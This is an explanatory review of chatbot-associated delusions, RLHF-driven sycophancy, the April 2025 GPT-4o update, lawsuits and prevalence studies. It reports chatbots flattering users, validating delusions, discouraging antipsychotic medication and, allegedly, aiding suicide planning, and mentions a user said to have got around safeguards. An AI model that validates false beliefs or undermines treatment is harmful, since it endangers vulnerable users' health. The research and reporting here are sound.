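# Chatbot-Related Delusions, AI Persuasion and the Debate over Existential Risk

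## Delusions, persuasion and existential risk: the basic terms

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that learn from huge collections of text to produce a likely continuation of whatever the user types. Since 2025 journalists, relatives and psychiatrists have described users who became deluded, or whose delusions grew worse, over weeks of heavy chatbot use. Researchers have also shown in experiments that a conversation with a chatbot can shift political opinions. Both harms are now part of an older debate over whether advanced AI could cause human extinction.

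The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard first raised the worry about delusions in an August 2023 editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*. *ChatGPT psychosis?* (Dolan, 2025) summarises his argument that talking to something that seems alive while knowing it is a machine creates a mental strain, which could set off psychosis in people already prone to it. The danger would be greater if the chatbot confirmed far-fetched ideas. No verified cases existed then, so Østergaard invented examples, such as a user who thinks a foreign intelligence agency is spying through the chatbot and another who believes they have devised a climate plan that will save the planet. Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* reports that he based his concern on little more than his own trials of ChatGPT and what he called a "gut feeling". By the time he returned to the subject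 in August 2025, users and relatives had written to him with stories much like the ones he had invented.

### Psychosis, delusion and a disputed name

Psychosis is a serious loss of contact with reality. It is a syndrome that occurs in several illnesses, schizophrenia and bipolar disorder among them. Its main signs are delusions and hallucinations, often alongside "negative" symptoms such as lost motivation and social withdrawal, as Tong, Gong and Yao (2026), in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, set out. A delusion is a fixed false belief that does not yield to contrary evidence. The World Health Organization's classification of diseases, ICD-11, adds that the belief must not be normal in the person's culture. A hallucination is a perception without an external stimulus, such as a voice in an empty room. (Computer scientists also use "hallucination" for a false statement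 that a chatbot produces, which is a different thing altogether.)

The press calls the new cases "AI psychosis". No diagnostic manual recognises the term, and most of the cases involve only part of what "psychosis" normally covers. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) compares reported cases with the symptom lists in ICD-11 and its American counterpart, DSM-5-TR. Delusions are the main symptom. Hallucinations are rare, and most of those on record involve reading a "voice" or an intention into text on a screen. Few reports describe the incoherent speech by which psychiatrists recognise disordered thought, though some describe long, rambling texts that user and chatbot wrote together. Users withdraw from other people but direct intense attention to the chatbot. Tong and colleagues interpret similar material differently, counting the withdrawal as a possible negative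 symptom and finding schizophrenia a useful comparison. Both teams rely largely on press accounts, which give too little detail to settle the disagreement.

The name also implies that AI causes the psychosis. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, note that a person who is already becoming ill may instead use a chatbot more and more, which may then make the illness worse. For this reason Au Yeung and colleagues prefer "AI-associated psychosis", meaning psychotic symptoms that begin or worsen during heavy chatbot use, whatever the cause. They add that the popular label has come to cover mania and emotional dependence too, and that existing diagnoses, such as ICD-11's acute and transient psychotic disorder, may fit some episodes.

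The arguments for a distinct name are mostly practical. A doctor who knows of the pattern will ask about chatbot use, and researchers cannot count cases without agreed criteria. There is also a clinical argument. People have had delusions about radios, satellites and the internet since each appeared, but a chatbot replies to the user, and its replies can add detail to the delusion.

Au Yeung and colleagues describe three recurring themes:

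- a spiritual or messianic mission, in which the user is awakening or has uncovered hidden truths about reality;
- a sentient or godlike AI, which the user may believe they have personally brought to life;
- a romance with the chatbot, which the user believes loves them back.

Tong and colleagues add persecution as a fourth, such as the belief that the FBI is after the user. Most reported cases begin with ordinary use for work or study, and the unusual beliefs build up gradually.

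### How training on approval can produce sycophancy

Nearly every proposed explanation of these cases includes sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy. Users are often right, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts agreement as sycophancy only when the user's claim, preference or self-assessment called for correction or resistance.

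The standard account of where it comes from starts with the way developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. They show people two replies to the same prompt and ask which is better. From many such choices they fit a reward model, a second program that gives every reply a score, r. In the usual version, the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is

σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)),

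so equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a bigger gap means a surer preference. The developers then adjust the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when RLHF makes a model more sycophantic. In the idealised case, training multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's reward score and β is how hard the developers optimise, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. The model comes to agree with a false belief more often exactly when e^(βr) is larger, on average, for replies that agree with the belief than for replies that correct it.

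In an invented example, a user states a false belief, and the original model agrees 30% of the time. Raters choose the agreeing reply over the correcting one 62 times in 100, which gives agreement a score advantage of about 0.5. With β = 2, the trained model agrees 54% of the time, and with β = 4, it agrees 76% of the time. So a mild preference among raters can make the model agree much more often. But if the original model already corrects the error reliably and agrees only 1% of the time, β = 2 raises the figure to less than 3%.

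The mathematics doesn't establish how strongly real raters prefer agreeable replies. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who work at Meta, checked three public datasets of human choices and found the preference weaker than the standard account suggests. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, raters preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which draws on annotators in five countries. It was often largest where the user was right. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The strength of the preference therefore depends greatly on whom a developer asks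 and how.

Inappropriate agreement can come from the prompt as well as from training. Across 14 models, the Meta team found that placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points, with no retraining. This is relevant to chatbots that remember their users.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of a product becoming sycophantic is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing it on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Users soon posted many examples of overblown praise on social media. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, asked for comments on an outline and got back "absolutely pivotal" and "a game-changer". The more serious problem was that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, as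 OpenAI described in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI's explanation fits the mechanism above. The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI's shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI called its fuller diagnosis an early assessment, and it had changed several things at once, including the handling of memory, so nobody outside the company can say how much the buttons contributed.

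The account is more definite about why nobody stopped the release. The standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model liked it, though a trial of whether users liked the model was unlikely to catch excessive eagerness to please them. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and relied on the favourable results.

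Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. Willison (2025) published a comparison of the leaked texts. OpenAI had previously instructed the model to "try to match the user's vibe", and now instructed it to "engage warmly yet honestly" and avoid "sycophantic flattery". Willison later added that the new prompt was a stopgap and that OpenAI had ruled out the old wording as the cause, though many readers had blamed it. OpenAI fixed the problem by restoring the previous version of the model, a process that began on Monday and took about a day. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch.

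Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, doubted that instructions could fix the underlying problem. He told Goldman that a developer who tells a model not to flatter might instead teach it "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious".

### Persuasion and how to read its size

A chatbot persuades when a conversation with it moves a person's attitude towards the position it argues for, whether its claims are true or false. Persuasion differs from sycophancy, which strengthens a view the user already held, because someone other than the user may have chosen the position. Overt persuasion takes place in a conversation devoted to changing the user's mind on an issue, while stealth persuasion inserts the arguments into a conversation about something else.

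The persuasive effect is the average shift compared with a control group. Suppose 1,000 people talk with a chatbot and then rate their support for rent control from 0 to 100. The chatbot argues for rent control with a randomly chosen half and talks about gardening with the rest. If the first group averages 58 and the second 52, the effect is 6 points.

These figures are points on the scale, and we cannot tell from them how many people changed sides. An average shift of 6 points could mean that everyone moved by 6, or that one person in ten moved by 60 and the rest did not move.

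To compare studies that use different scales, researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers spread. If the standard deviation in the example is 24 points, the effect is 6 ÷ 24 = 0.25 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, the middle person in the persuaded group would be at about the 60th percentile of the control group.

### Existential risk and the two disputes

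Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass death or social collapse. Existential risk is narrower and covers only human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's future. Much of the worry about AI concerns alignment, the task of making a system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. The fear is that a system far more capable than today's chatbots could pursue something else and people could not stop it.

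The first dispute is over whether talk of extinction draws attention and money away from the harms of AI systems already in public use, including delusions and manipulation. Some critics argue that it does. Others reply that people who worry about one of these dangers tend to worry about the other.

The second dispute is about what the GPT-4o update is evidence of. Some see it as a small alignment failure, and so a hint of what could go wrong with stronger systems. Others see it as an ordinary product fault that OpenAI reversed within days and that tells us little about catastrophe.

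### What each kind of evidence can show

Research on chatbot-related delusions is new. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, found 119 articles on such harms. They describe the seven that dealt with AI psychosis as heavily conceptual. Østergaard has asked for clinical case reports, interviews with patients and experiments, because each answers a different question.

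A case report can establish what happened and in what order, especially if the clinician has read the chat log, but not what would have happened without the chatbot. Even a large number of case reports cannot be used to calculate a rate, because dramatic cases reach journalists and doctors while heavy users who come to no harm go unrecorded, as Au Yeung and colleagues point out. Health records cover many more patients, but they contain only what clinicians thought to ask and write down. Company figures come closest to covering all users, though they depend on the company's own software for detecting signs of illness, which outsiders have not checked.

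Chat logs preserve the exact wording on both sides, though they usually come from people who chose to share them. Researchers who send scripted messages to a language model learn how it replies to a deluded user, but not how the reply affects a person. A mathematical model, such as that of Shapira and colleagues, can show that a mechanism would work under stated assumptions, but not whether people meet those assumptions.

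Only a randomised trial tests cause directly, because chance alone decides which chatbot each participant talks to. Researchers can run one on political opinions fairly easily, but they cannot ethically try to make volunteers psychotic, so trials related to delusion have to measure milder outcomes, such as how confident people become in a mistaken belief. Even a good trial usually takes place in an artificial setting, with paid participants and a set topic. In a field experiment, researchers give up some of that control to see what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes.

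## Case reports and lawsuits

Clinical case reports of AI-associated psychosis began to appear in late 2025. Four of them follow a patient from chatbot use through treatment to outcome, and in three of these, someone other than the patient read the chat log. All four patients also had other risk factors for psychosis.

### Four patients

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes Ms A, a 26-year-old medical professional who understood how language models work. She took an antidepressant and methylphenidate, a stimulant for attention-deficit disorder, and had never been psychotic or manic. After a "36-hour sleep deficit" on call, she began using GPT-4o, partly to find out whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. During another sleepless night, she gave it details about him and urged it to use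 "magical realism energy". ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible, but it listed traces he had left online and wrote that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As her conviction grew, it told her, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something."

Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and talking fast. She believed that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her brother. Doctors stopped the stimulant, tapered the antidepressant and tried three antipsychotics in turn. Her delusions cleared on the third, cariprazine, and she went home after a week. Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the cariprazine and restarted the stimulant and the antidepressant. She went back to ChatGPT, named it Alfred and talked with it at length about a developing relationship,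 "to see if the boy liked me". It now ran on GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Three months later, short of sleep after a flight, she again believed she was in contact with her brother, and also that ChatGPT was taking over her phone. She spent three days in hospital, went back on cariprazine and recovered.

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s with no psychiatric history who took psilocybin mushrooms, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event. Over the next week he slept about five hours in six nights and became manic, a state of very high mood and energy with racing thoughts. He used GPT-4o for "post-psychedelic integration", or making sense of the drug experience, and came to believe that his brain was now perfect and that scientists should study its link with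 AI.

He later gave his doctors a transcript that runs from the days after the event to his wait in the emergency department. Some of ChatGPT's advice was sensible, such as to get enough sleep, not to leave his job without a plan, and not to release an unedited two-hour recording of his thoughts. Most of its other responses fed his grandiosity. It told him he had "completed Level 1 of Enlightenment" and suggested branding for his revelations. When he asked what mania was, it replied that manic people usually lose insight, whereas he was checking in and wanting care. It also discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic the hospital had just prescribed, and he refused the drug, citing the chatbot.

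Doctors detained him under the Mental Health Act. On the ward he accepted olanzapine and sleeping tablets, and staff wrote "no ChatGPT" into his care plan. He improved over two weeks and later spent six weeks in a private hospital, where he stopped taking olanzapine against medical advice but still recovered. He later called the episode a "drug, music, AI, spiritual psychosis". Shah and Morrin think the drugs were the more likely cause and describe any contribution from the chatbot as speculative.

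In *Digital Echo Chambers* (2026), Aquilina describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents brought her to hospital after a week of cold symptoms, total insomnia, confusion and bizarre behaviour. She had delusions of grandeur, believed that other people could hear her thoughts, and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her parents had confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages exchanged with a chatbot over three months. The chatbot had assured her that someone she liked returned her feelings and, when she asked about past lives, had suggested that she had supernatural powers. Tests found no physical cause. Her manic symptoms cleared over three weeks of intensive treatment at home, with olanzapine and a short course of sedatives. About two months after she first came to hospital, she had a depressive episode, and doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder. She had many other risk factors,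 including earlier depression, a family history of mood disorder, bullying, pressure at school, a probable virus and highly caffeinated energy drinks.

*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a different kind of harm, in which a chatbot interfered with treatment. The patient, a 19-year-old man, believed that coded messages in online media were guiding him on a mission. A clinic for first-episode psychosis prescribed paliperidone, an antipsychotic, but after six weeks he had improved little, and his parents noticed that he spent most evenings alone with a chatbot. A peer-support worker who had won his trust learned that he called it Noah and felt that nobody else understood him. The chatbot had endorsed his belief that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses.

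The clinicians moved him to long-acting injections so he no longer had to decide every day whether to take a tablet. They avoided arguing over whether Noah was right and talked about the harm its advice had done. He agreed with them to delete the chat history, switch off the chatbot's memory and use the chatbot only briefly and under supervision. Over about three months his delusions weakened, and he grew disappointed with the chatbot for misleading him. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas call their account a "vignette", a word doctors use for composites as well as real patients, and they quote no chat log. Their account is therefore weaker evidence than the reports on Ms A and the man who took psilocybin.

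### Catalyst, amplifier, coauthor or object

Matthew Flathers, Spencer Roux and John Torous proposed a way to sort such cases in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026. Torous is a psychiatrist at Harvard, Flathers is a computer scientist and Roux contributes a patient's perspective. They classify a case by the role of the chatbot:

- As a catalyst, it sets off psychotic symptoms in a person who had no history of them.
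- As an amplifier, it makes existing symptoms worse by validating distorted ideas.
- As a coauthor, it develops a harmful story with the user over many exchanges, which may end in risky action.
- As an object, it is what the delusion is about. The user may think it sentient, for example, or believe that it is persecuting them.

In 2021, a British teenager broke into Windsor Castle intending to kill the Queen, after a chatbot had encouraged his belief that he was an assassin. In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?* (2026), Torous gives this case as an example of a chatbot acting as coauthor of a delusion.

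The 19-year-old's case is the easiest to classify. He already had delusions when his chatbot use escalated, so Noah was an amplifier. The case of the man who took psilocybin probably also involved an amplifier, but only under a loose definition. Torous describes the amplifier role as one for patients with a documented history of psychosis, which this man did not have. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) require only that symptoms were already present. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, they found that amplifiers were the most common type among patients at Vanderbilt University. The psilocybin user's chatbot was also something of a coauthor, since it helped him plan how to publicise his revelations.

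Ms A is the best candidate for a catalyst case, because she had never been psychotic and her delusion took shape during the conversation. But the chatbot was also the object of her delusions, since she thought it was testing her and later that it was taking over her phone. The girl could also count as a catalyst case, as nothing like this had happened to her before. But she turned out to have bipolar disorder, which often starts in the teens and was more likely given her family history. Torous describes a similar difficulty with an imagined patient who is developing schizophrenia and decides that a chatbot has supernatural powers. He says the schizophrenia would probably still develop without the chatbot.

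A doctor can't tell from the symptoms alone whether a chatbot was a catalyst. That depends on whether the person would have become ill anyway, which a case report doesn't establish. Torous thinks that true catalyst cases are very rare and that press reports can hardly ever prove one. The other labels are more useful in practice. A doctor who recognises a chatbot as an amplifier, for example, has a reason to limit its use whatever caused the illness.

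### What happened when the patients stopped

When doctors suspect that a drug is causing a side effect, they stop it and see whether the patient improves. If the symptom returns when the patient takes the drug again, they suspect the drug much more strongly. Ms A's recovery in hospital and relapse after going back to ChatGPT resemble such a test, but she had also stopped her antipsychotic, restarted her stimulant and lost sleep, any of which could have brought the psychosis back. Pierre and colleagues point out that her second set of delusions arose largely without encouragement from ChatGPT, so they accept that its role might have been "more coincidental than causal". But they think, based on the log of her first episode, that the chatbot clearly helped those delusions to form.

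The recoveries are also hard to interpret, because several things changed at once. The man who took psilocybin lost access to ChatGPT at about the same time as he stopped taking drugs, began to sleep and started olanzapine. The 19-year-old cut down his chatbot use while his injections were taking effect, and Palaniyappan and Krishnadas observe that his stability closely followed his acceptance of the injections. The girl lost her phone and also started an antipsychotic. The doctors didn't change one thing at a time because it would have been unethical.

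Sleep makes the problem harder, because lost sleep may be both a rival explanation and an effect of the chatbot. Lack of sleep can trigger mania, and a chatbot that is always available can keep a person awake. The girl said she used to stay up for five hours at night talking to hers. If a chatbot kept someone awake, some of the harm from lost sleep would come from the chatbot, though not from its agreement with the user. Ms A lost the first night's sleep to work and the second to ChatGPT. Making a model perfectly honest might not prevent this kind of harm.

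The logs do establish what the chatbots wrote and when. ChatGPT discouraged a manic man from taking his medicine, and he told the hospital that this had influenced his refusal. That was harmful even if psilocybin caused all of his psychosis. According to *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, a woman complained to the US Federal Trade Commission that ChatGPT had told her son, during a delusional breakdown, to stop taking his medication and stop listening to his parents. Hers was one of seven complaints to the agency about chatbots and delusions. Pierre and colleagues also mention an earlier published case in which a patient became psychotic after taking sodium bromide at a chatbot's suggestion. The cause is much easier to trace in that case because bromide is a known poison, so the explanation doesn't depend on whether flattery can make a person psychotic.

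A full transcript of one chat can still omit important context. The man's transcript contains no request for flattery, but Shah and Morrin note that he may have asked for it in another chat that they never saw. He later gave the same prompt to a different language model, which suggested that he talk to a doctor. This is some evidence that the first model's replies were avoidable, though the second model's chat did not follow days of conversation about his awakening.

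### Cases from the press, and Allan Brooks

Far more cases have appeared in the press than in medical journals. Hamilton Morrin, who co-wrote the report on the man who took psilocybin, led a 2026 review in *The Lancet Psychiatry* of 20 cases reported in the press. The review's central proposal is that cases typically follow a path that *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) outlines. A person starts using a chatbot, gradually drifts away from shared reality while developing an idea with it, and finally acts on the idea. The review found recurring themes of spiritual mission, godlike AI and romance, which Au Yeung and colleagues also describe.

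In *Delusions by design?*, an earlier version based on about 15 cases, Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) suggest that people prone to psychosis are quick to see intention behind events, and that a chatbot designed to seem human plays on this tendency. The chatbot's sycophancy and memory of past chats then strengthen the person's conviction. They recommend "digital advance statements", in which a patient's plan for preventing relapse becomes part of the chatbot's instructions. They conclude that chatbots appear to reinforce delusions, but that there is no evidence that they cause schizophrenia in people who would not otherwise have had it.

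The sources support only a cautious conclusion. Torous warns that news stories may leave out medical facts, such as a family history of schizophrenia. But some come with very long transcripts, and the best known is that of Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter from Ontario. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman reported his case in the *New York Times* in August 2025.

Brooks, then 47, asked ChatGPT a simple question about pi. Over the next three weeks, and some 300 hours of conversation, he came to believe that he and ChatGPT had invented a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet. He tried to warn security agencies. He asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether any of this was real, and it kept reassuring him. He stopped believing it when he described the theory to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was true close to zero.

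Brooks's case looks like evidence that a chatbot can be a catalyst for psychosis, because he had no history of mental illness, but experts disagreed on whether he had been psychotic. A Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the transcript for the newspaper saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features, and noted that Brooks had been using cannabis. Brooks's therapist did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. Brooks also gave up the belief once another chatbot contradicted it, whereas a delusion in the strict sense does not yield to contrary evidence. His may have been a mistaken belief sustained by a persuasive partner. If so, the case is less relevant to psychiatry but more worrying for everyone else, because it would mean that people can be drawn into a delusional spiral without being ill.

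### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had begun using ChatGPT for schoolwork the previous autumn. In August 2025 his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. They allege that ChatGPT became their son's closest confidant, discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him to plan his death. They also allege that OpenAI put a quick release of GPT-4o ahead of safety.

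In a November 2025 court filing, OpenAI denied that it had caused Raine's death. It said that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the terms of use by getting around its safeguards. On the day his parents sued, the company had conceded that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

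The suit concerns encouragement of suicide rather than delusion, but the dispute over cause is much the same as in the clinical cases. OpenAI points to a danger that existed before the chatbot was involved, and the parents to what the chatbot wrote. In the debate over extinction, Nate Soares, who campaigns against the development of superhuman AI, cites the case as a warning about more powerful systems.

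### The suits against Character.AI

The earliest of these lawsuits were against Character.AI, a service on which users talk with invented characters. Megan Garcia sued the company and Google in October 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, in Florida. She alleged that a chatbot drew him into an emotional and sexualised relationship. Character.AI argued, among other things, that the US Constitution protects a chatbot's output as free speech. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to accept that argument so early in the case and let most of the claims go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides only whether they would be grounds for a case, so the ruling did not settle whether the chatbot contributed to the death.

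In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas on undisclosed terms. The settlements ended the claims without a court finding on what caused the deaths and injuries.

### The suits against OpenAI

In November 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law filed seven suits against OpenAI in California. Four of the suits concerned suicides. In the other three, the plaintiffs, including Brooks, alleged that ChatGPT had drawn them into delusions. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the claims.

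The following month the estate of Suzanne Adams sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, had killed her and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. His chats with ChatGPT, which he had partly posted online, show how closely a chatbot can fit its replies to a person's fears. According to press reports that Augustin and colleagues cite, when he asked ChatGPT to check a Chinese food receipt for hidden messages, it found supposed references to his mother, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol. When his mother grew angry that he had switched off their shared printer, it suggested she was reacting like someone "protecting a surveillance asset".

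People continued to file suits through 2026. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* reports that a Canadian mother sued in June over her daughter's suicide. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a July suit by a Californian with bipolar disorder, who alleged that ChatGPT had deepened delusions he had shared with it and encouraged him to attempt suicide. In an October suit, described in Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the medicine that was keeping her alive. Their suit resembles the clinical cases in which a chatbot interfered with treatment.

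Four more lawsuits were filed on 14 October 2026, and a press release from Tech Justice Law (2026) gives the plaintiffs' account, still unproven, of three of them. The father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide, alleges that philosophical conversations with ChatGPT over three months convinced his son that life was suffering. Tech Justice Law describes the boy as healthy, with no history of mental illness, and says the police found no family or emotional cause. Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, both now recovering, allege that ChatGPT made them psychotic. Hill had wanted to communicate with a loved one who had died, much as Ms A had.

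California courts have brought many of the suits together in San Francisco as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, so that one court can handle their shared questions. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Tech Justice Law and its partners had filed a dozen complaints before the October ones and expected the new cases to join the same proceeding. OpenAI has raised another defence in a Florida federal court, where a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The company has asked the court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

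If one of the Californian cases reaches a jury, the plaintiffs will generally have to show that ChatGPT was a "substantial factor" in the harm, but not that it was the only cause. A person's existing vulnerability does not rule that out, but a factor does not normally count as substantial if the same harm would have happened without it. Jurors would therefore have to decide whether the harm would have happened without ChatGPT, which the psychiatrists could not determine in Ms A's case. The jurors might have better evidence, because a court can order a company to hand over complete chat logs and internal documents, which no case report has had.

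State governments have brought claims that depend less on what caused any one person's illness. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states did so on 14 October. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the October suits mainly accuse OpenAI of falsely advertising ChatGPT as safe, particularly to parents, while the chatbot encouraged delusions, failed to discourage suicide and gave dangerous medical advice. The states also cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI set out to make users dependent. Texas also brought a consumer-protection suit against OpenAI and Altman in October, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

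## How often it happens: health records, company figures and surveys

Two hospital systems, one in Tennessee and one in Denmark, have searched their records for patients whom chatbots may have harmed, and each found a few dozen. OpenAI's figures imply that hundreds of thousands of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania every week. The hospital and company figures can both be right because they cover different people over different periods. Neither set shows how many of these people would have been well without a chatbot.

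### Twenty-eight patients at Vanderbilt

Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville examined their records after noticing more patients arriving with AI-related delusions, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). Bergson and colleagues searched for AI-related words in the progress notes of 215,712 people who received mental health care there between December 2022 and mid-April 2026. They kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder and read the notes to discard accidental matches, which left 73 patients.

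The team classed 28 of the 73 patients as having AI psychosis because chatbot use had made their psychosis worse. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use. The other 17 had used a chatbot for something ordinary, such as finding recipes. Two raters agreed on 86% of the classifications, and a third person settled the rest. The second group suggests that people can have delusions about AI without using a chatbot, though some of those patients may have used one without anyone recording it.

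The patients with AI psychosis were mostly men (19 of 28), with a median age of 27.5. Seventeen were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 8 of the 28 who had delusions about AI and 3 of the 17 ordinary users. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages are vulnerable because they are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. Another possible explanation is that doctors usually take a fuller history when someone first becomes psychotic, so they may be more likely to hear about a chatbot.

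Of the 28 patients with a first psychotic episode, 24 had already had outpatient psychiatric treatment and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital. The raters judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases, was the object of the delusion in six and was a catalyst in only three. One case fitted no category. They did not class the chatbot as a coauthor of the delusion in any case, perhaps because a doctor's note seldom records how a delusion developed over many messages.

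Twenty-four of the 28 cases entered the records after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Bergson and colleagues say this fits the model's known sycophancy, but that their study design cannot establish cause. The timing is weak evidence. The months after the release make up 57% of the study period, so about 16 of the 28 cases would be expected in those months even if the rate were constant, and ChatGPT was also gaining users over that time. The notes mention ChatGPT in only 15 cases, and GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o as its default model well before the study ended.

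The 28 cases among 215,712 patients amount to 0.013%, or about 1 in 7,700. The denominator includes everyone who received mental health care, including people with depression or anxiety, but only patients with a psychotic disorder could count as cases. Bergson and colleagues also describe the figure as conditional on a psychosis diagnosis, but they do not report how many patients had one. If, for example, 5% did, the rate among them would be about 0.26%, twenty times as high.

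### The Danish records

Østergaard, whose 2023 editorial first raised the worry, looked for cases in the Central Denmark Region with his Aarhus colleagues Sidse Godske Olsen and Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen. The region's psychiatric service covers about 1.4 million residents. According to *AI and mental health* (Petrova 2026), they searched more than ten million notes on nearly 54,000 patients, dated from September 2022 to June 2025. They searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings that ChatGPT had supplied at their request.

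The search found 181 notes on 126 patients. Olsen and Reinecke-Tellefsen read them independently, discussed any disagreements, and concluded that 38 patients had possibly come to harm. The largest group, 11 patients, had delusions. Six cases involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, five involved eating disorders (one patient, for example, used a chatbot to fixate on calories), and fewer than five involved mania. The researchers also found 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness, and 20 who used them for practical tasks.

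The Danish team used a looser standard than the Vanderbilt team. It counted patients whose chatbot use potentially contributed to any psychiatric symptom, even without a diagnosis of psychosis. But its search terms were narrower, so it would have missed a note that mentioned only Gemini or Character.AI.

The records must have missed most chatbot use. They mention it for about one patient in 430, even though the group's median age was 27, and staff did not routinely ask about it. Østergaard calls the 38 patients "the tip of the iceberg", but the number of unrecorded cases is hard to estimate because a patient or relative is probably more likely to mention a chatbot that has caused trouble than one that has helped with an everyday task.

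Clinicians can also overcount cases. A patient whose delusions would have worsened anyway still counts as a case if a chatbot appears in their history. A doctor who has read about AI psychosis may be quicker to blame the chatbot, and a family may find that explanation easier to accept than schizophrenia. This is a bigger concern at Vanderbilt, where the search ran until April 2026, than in Denmark, where the search ended before the best-known press reports. Aarhus University's *New research* reports a clear rise over time in notes about possibly harmful use, but this could reflect more harm, more users or more attentive staff.

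Nobody has measured how often Vanderbilt's clinicians wrongly blamed a chatbot or how often they failed to record a genuine case. If they were wrong in half of the 28 cases and recorded only one in ten of the genuine ones, the true number would be 140. If they were wrong in half but recorded every genuine case, it would be 14.

### OpenAI's weekly figures

The only estimates for chatbot users at large come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). In a given week, by its estimate:

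- about 0.07% of active users show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania;
- about 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent;
- about 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

Some people fall into more than one group, so the percentages can't be added up. The corresponding shares of messages are smaller, at 0.01%, 0.05% and 0.03%, though the message figure for suicide also includes implicit signs.

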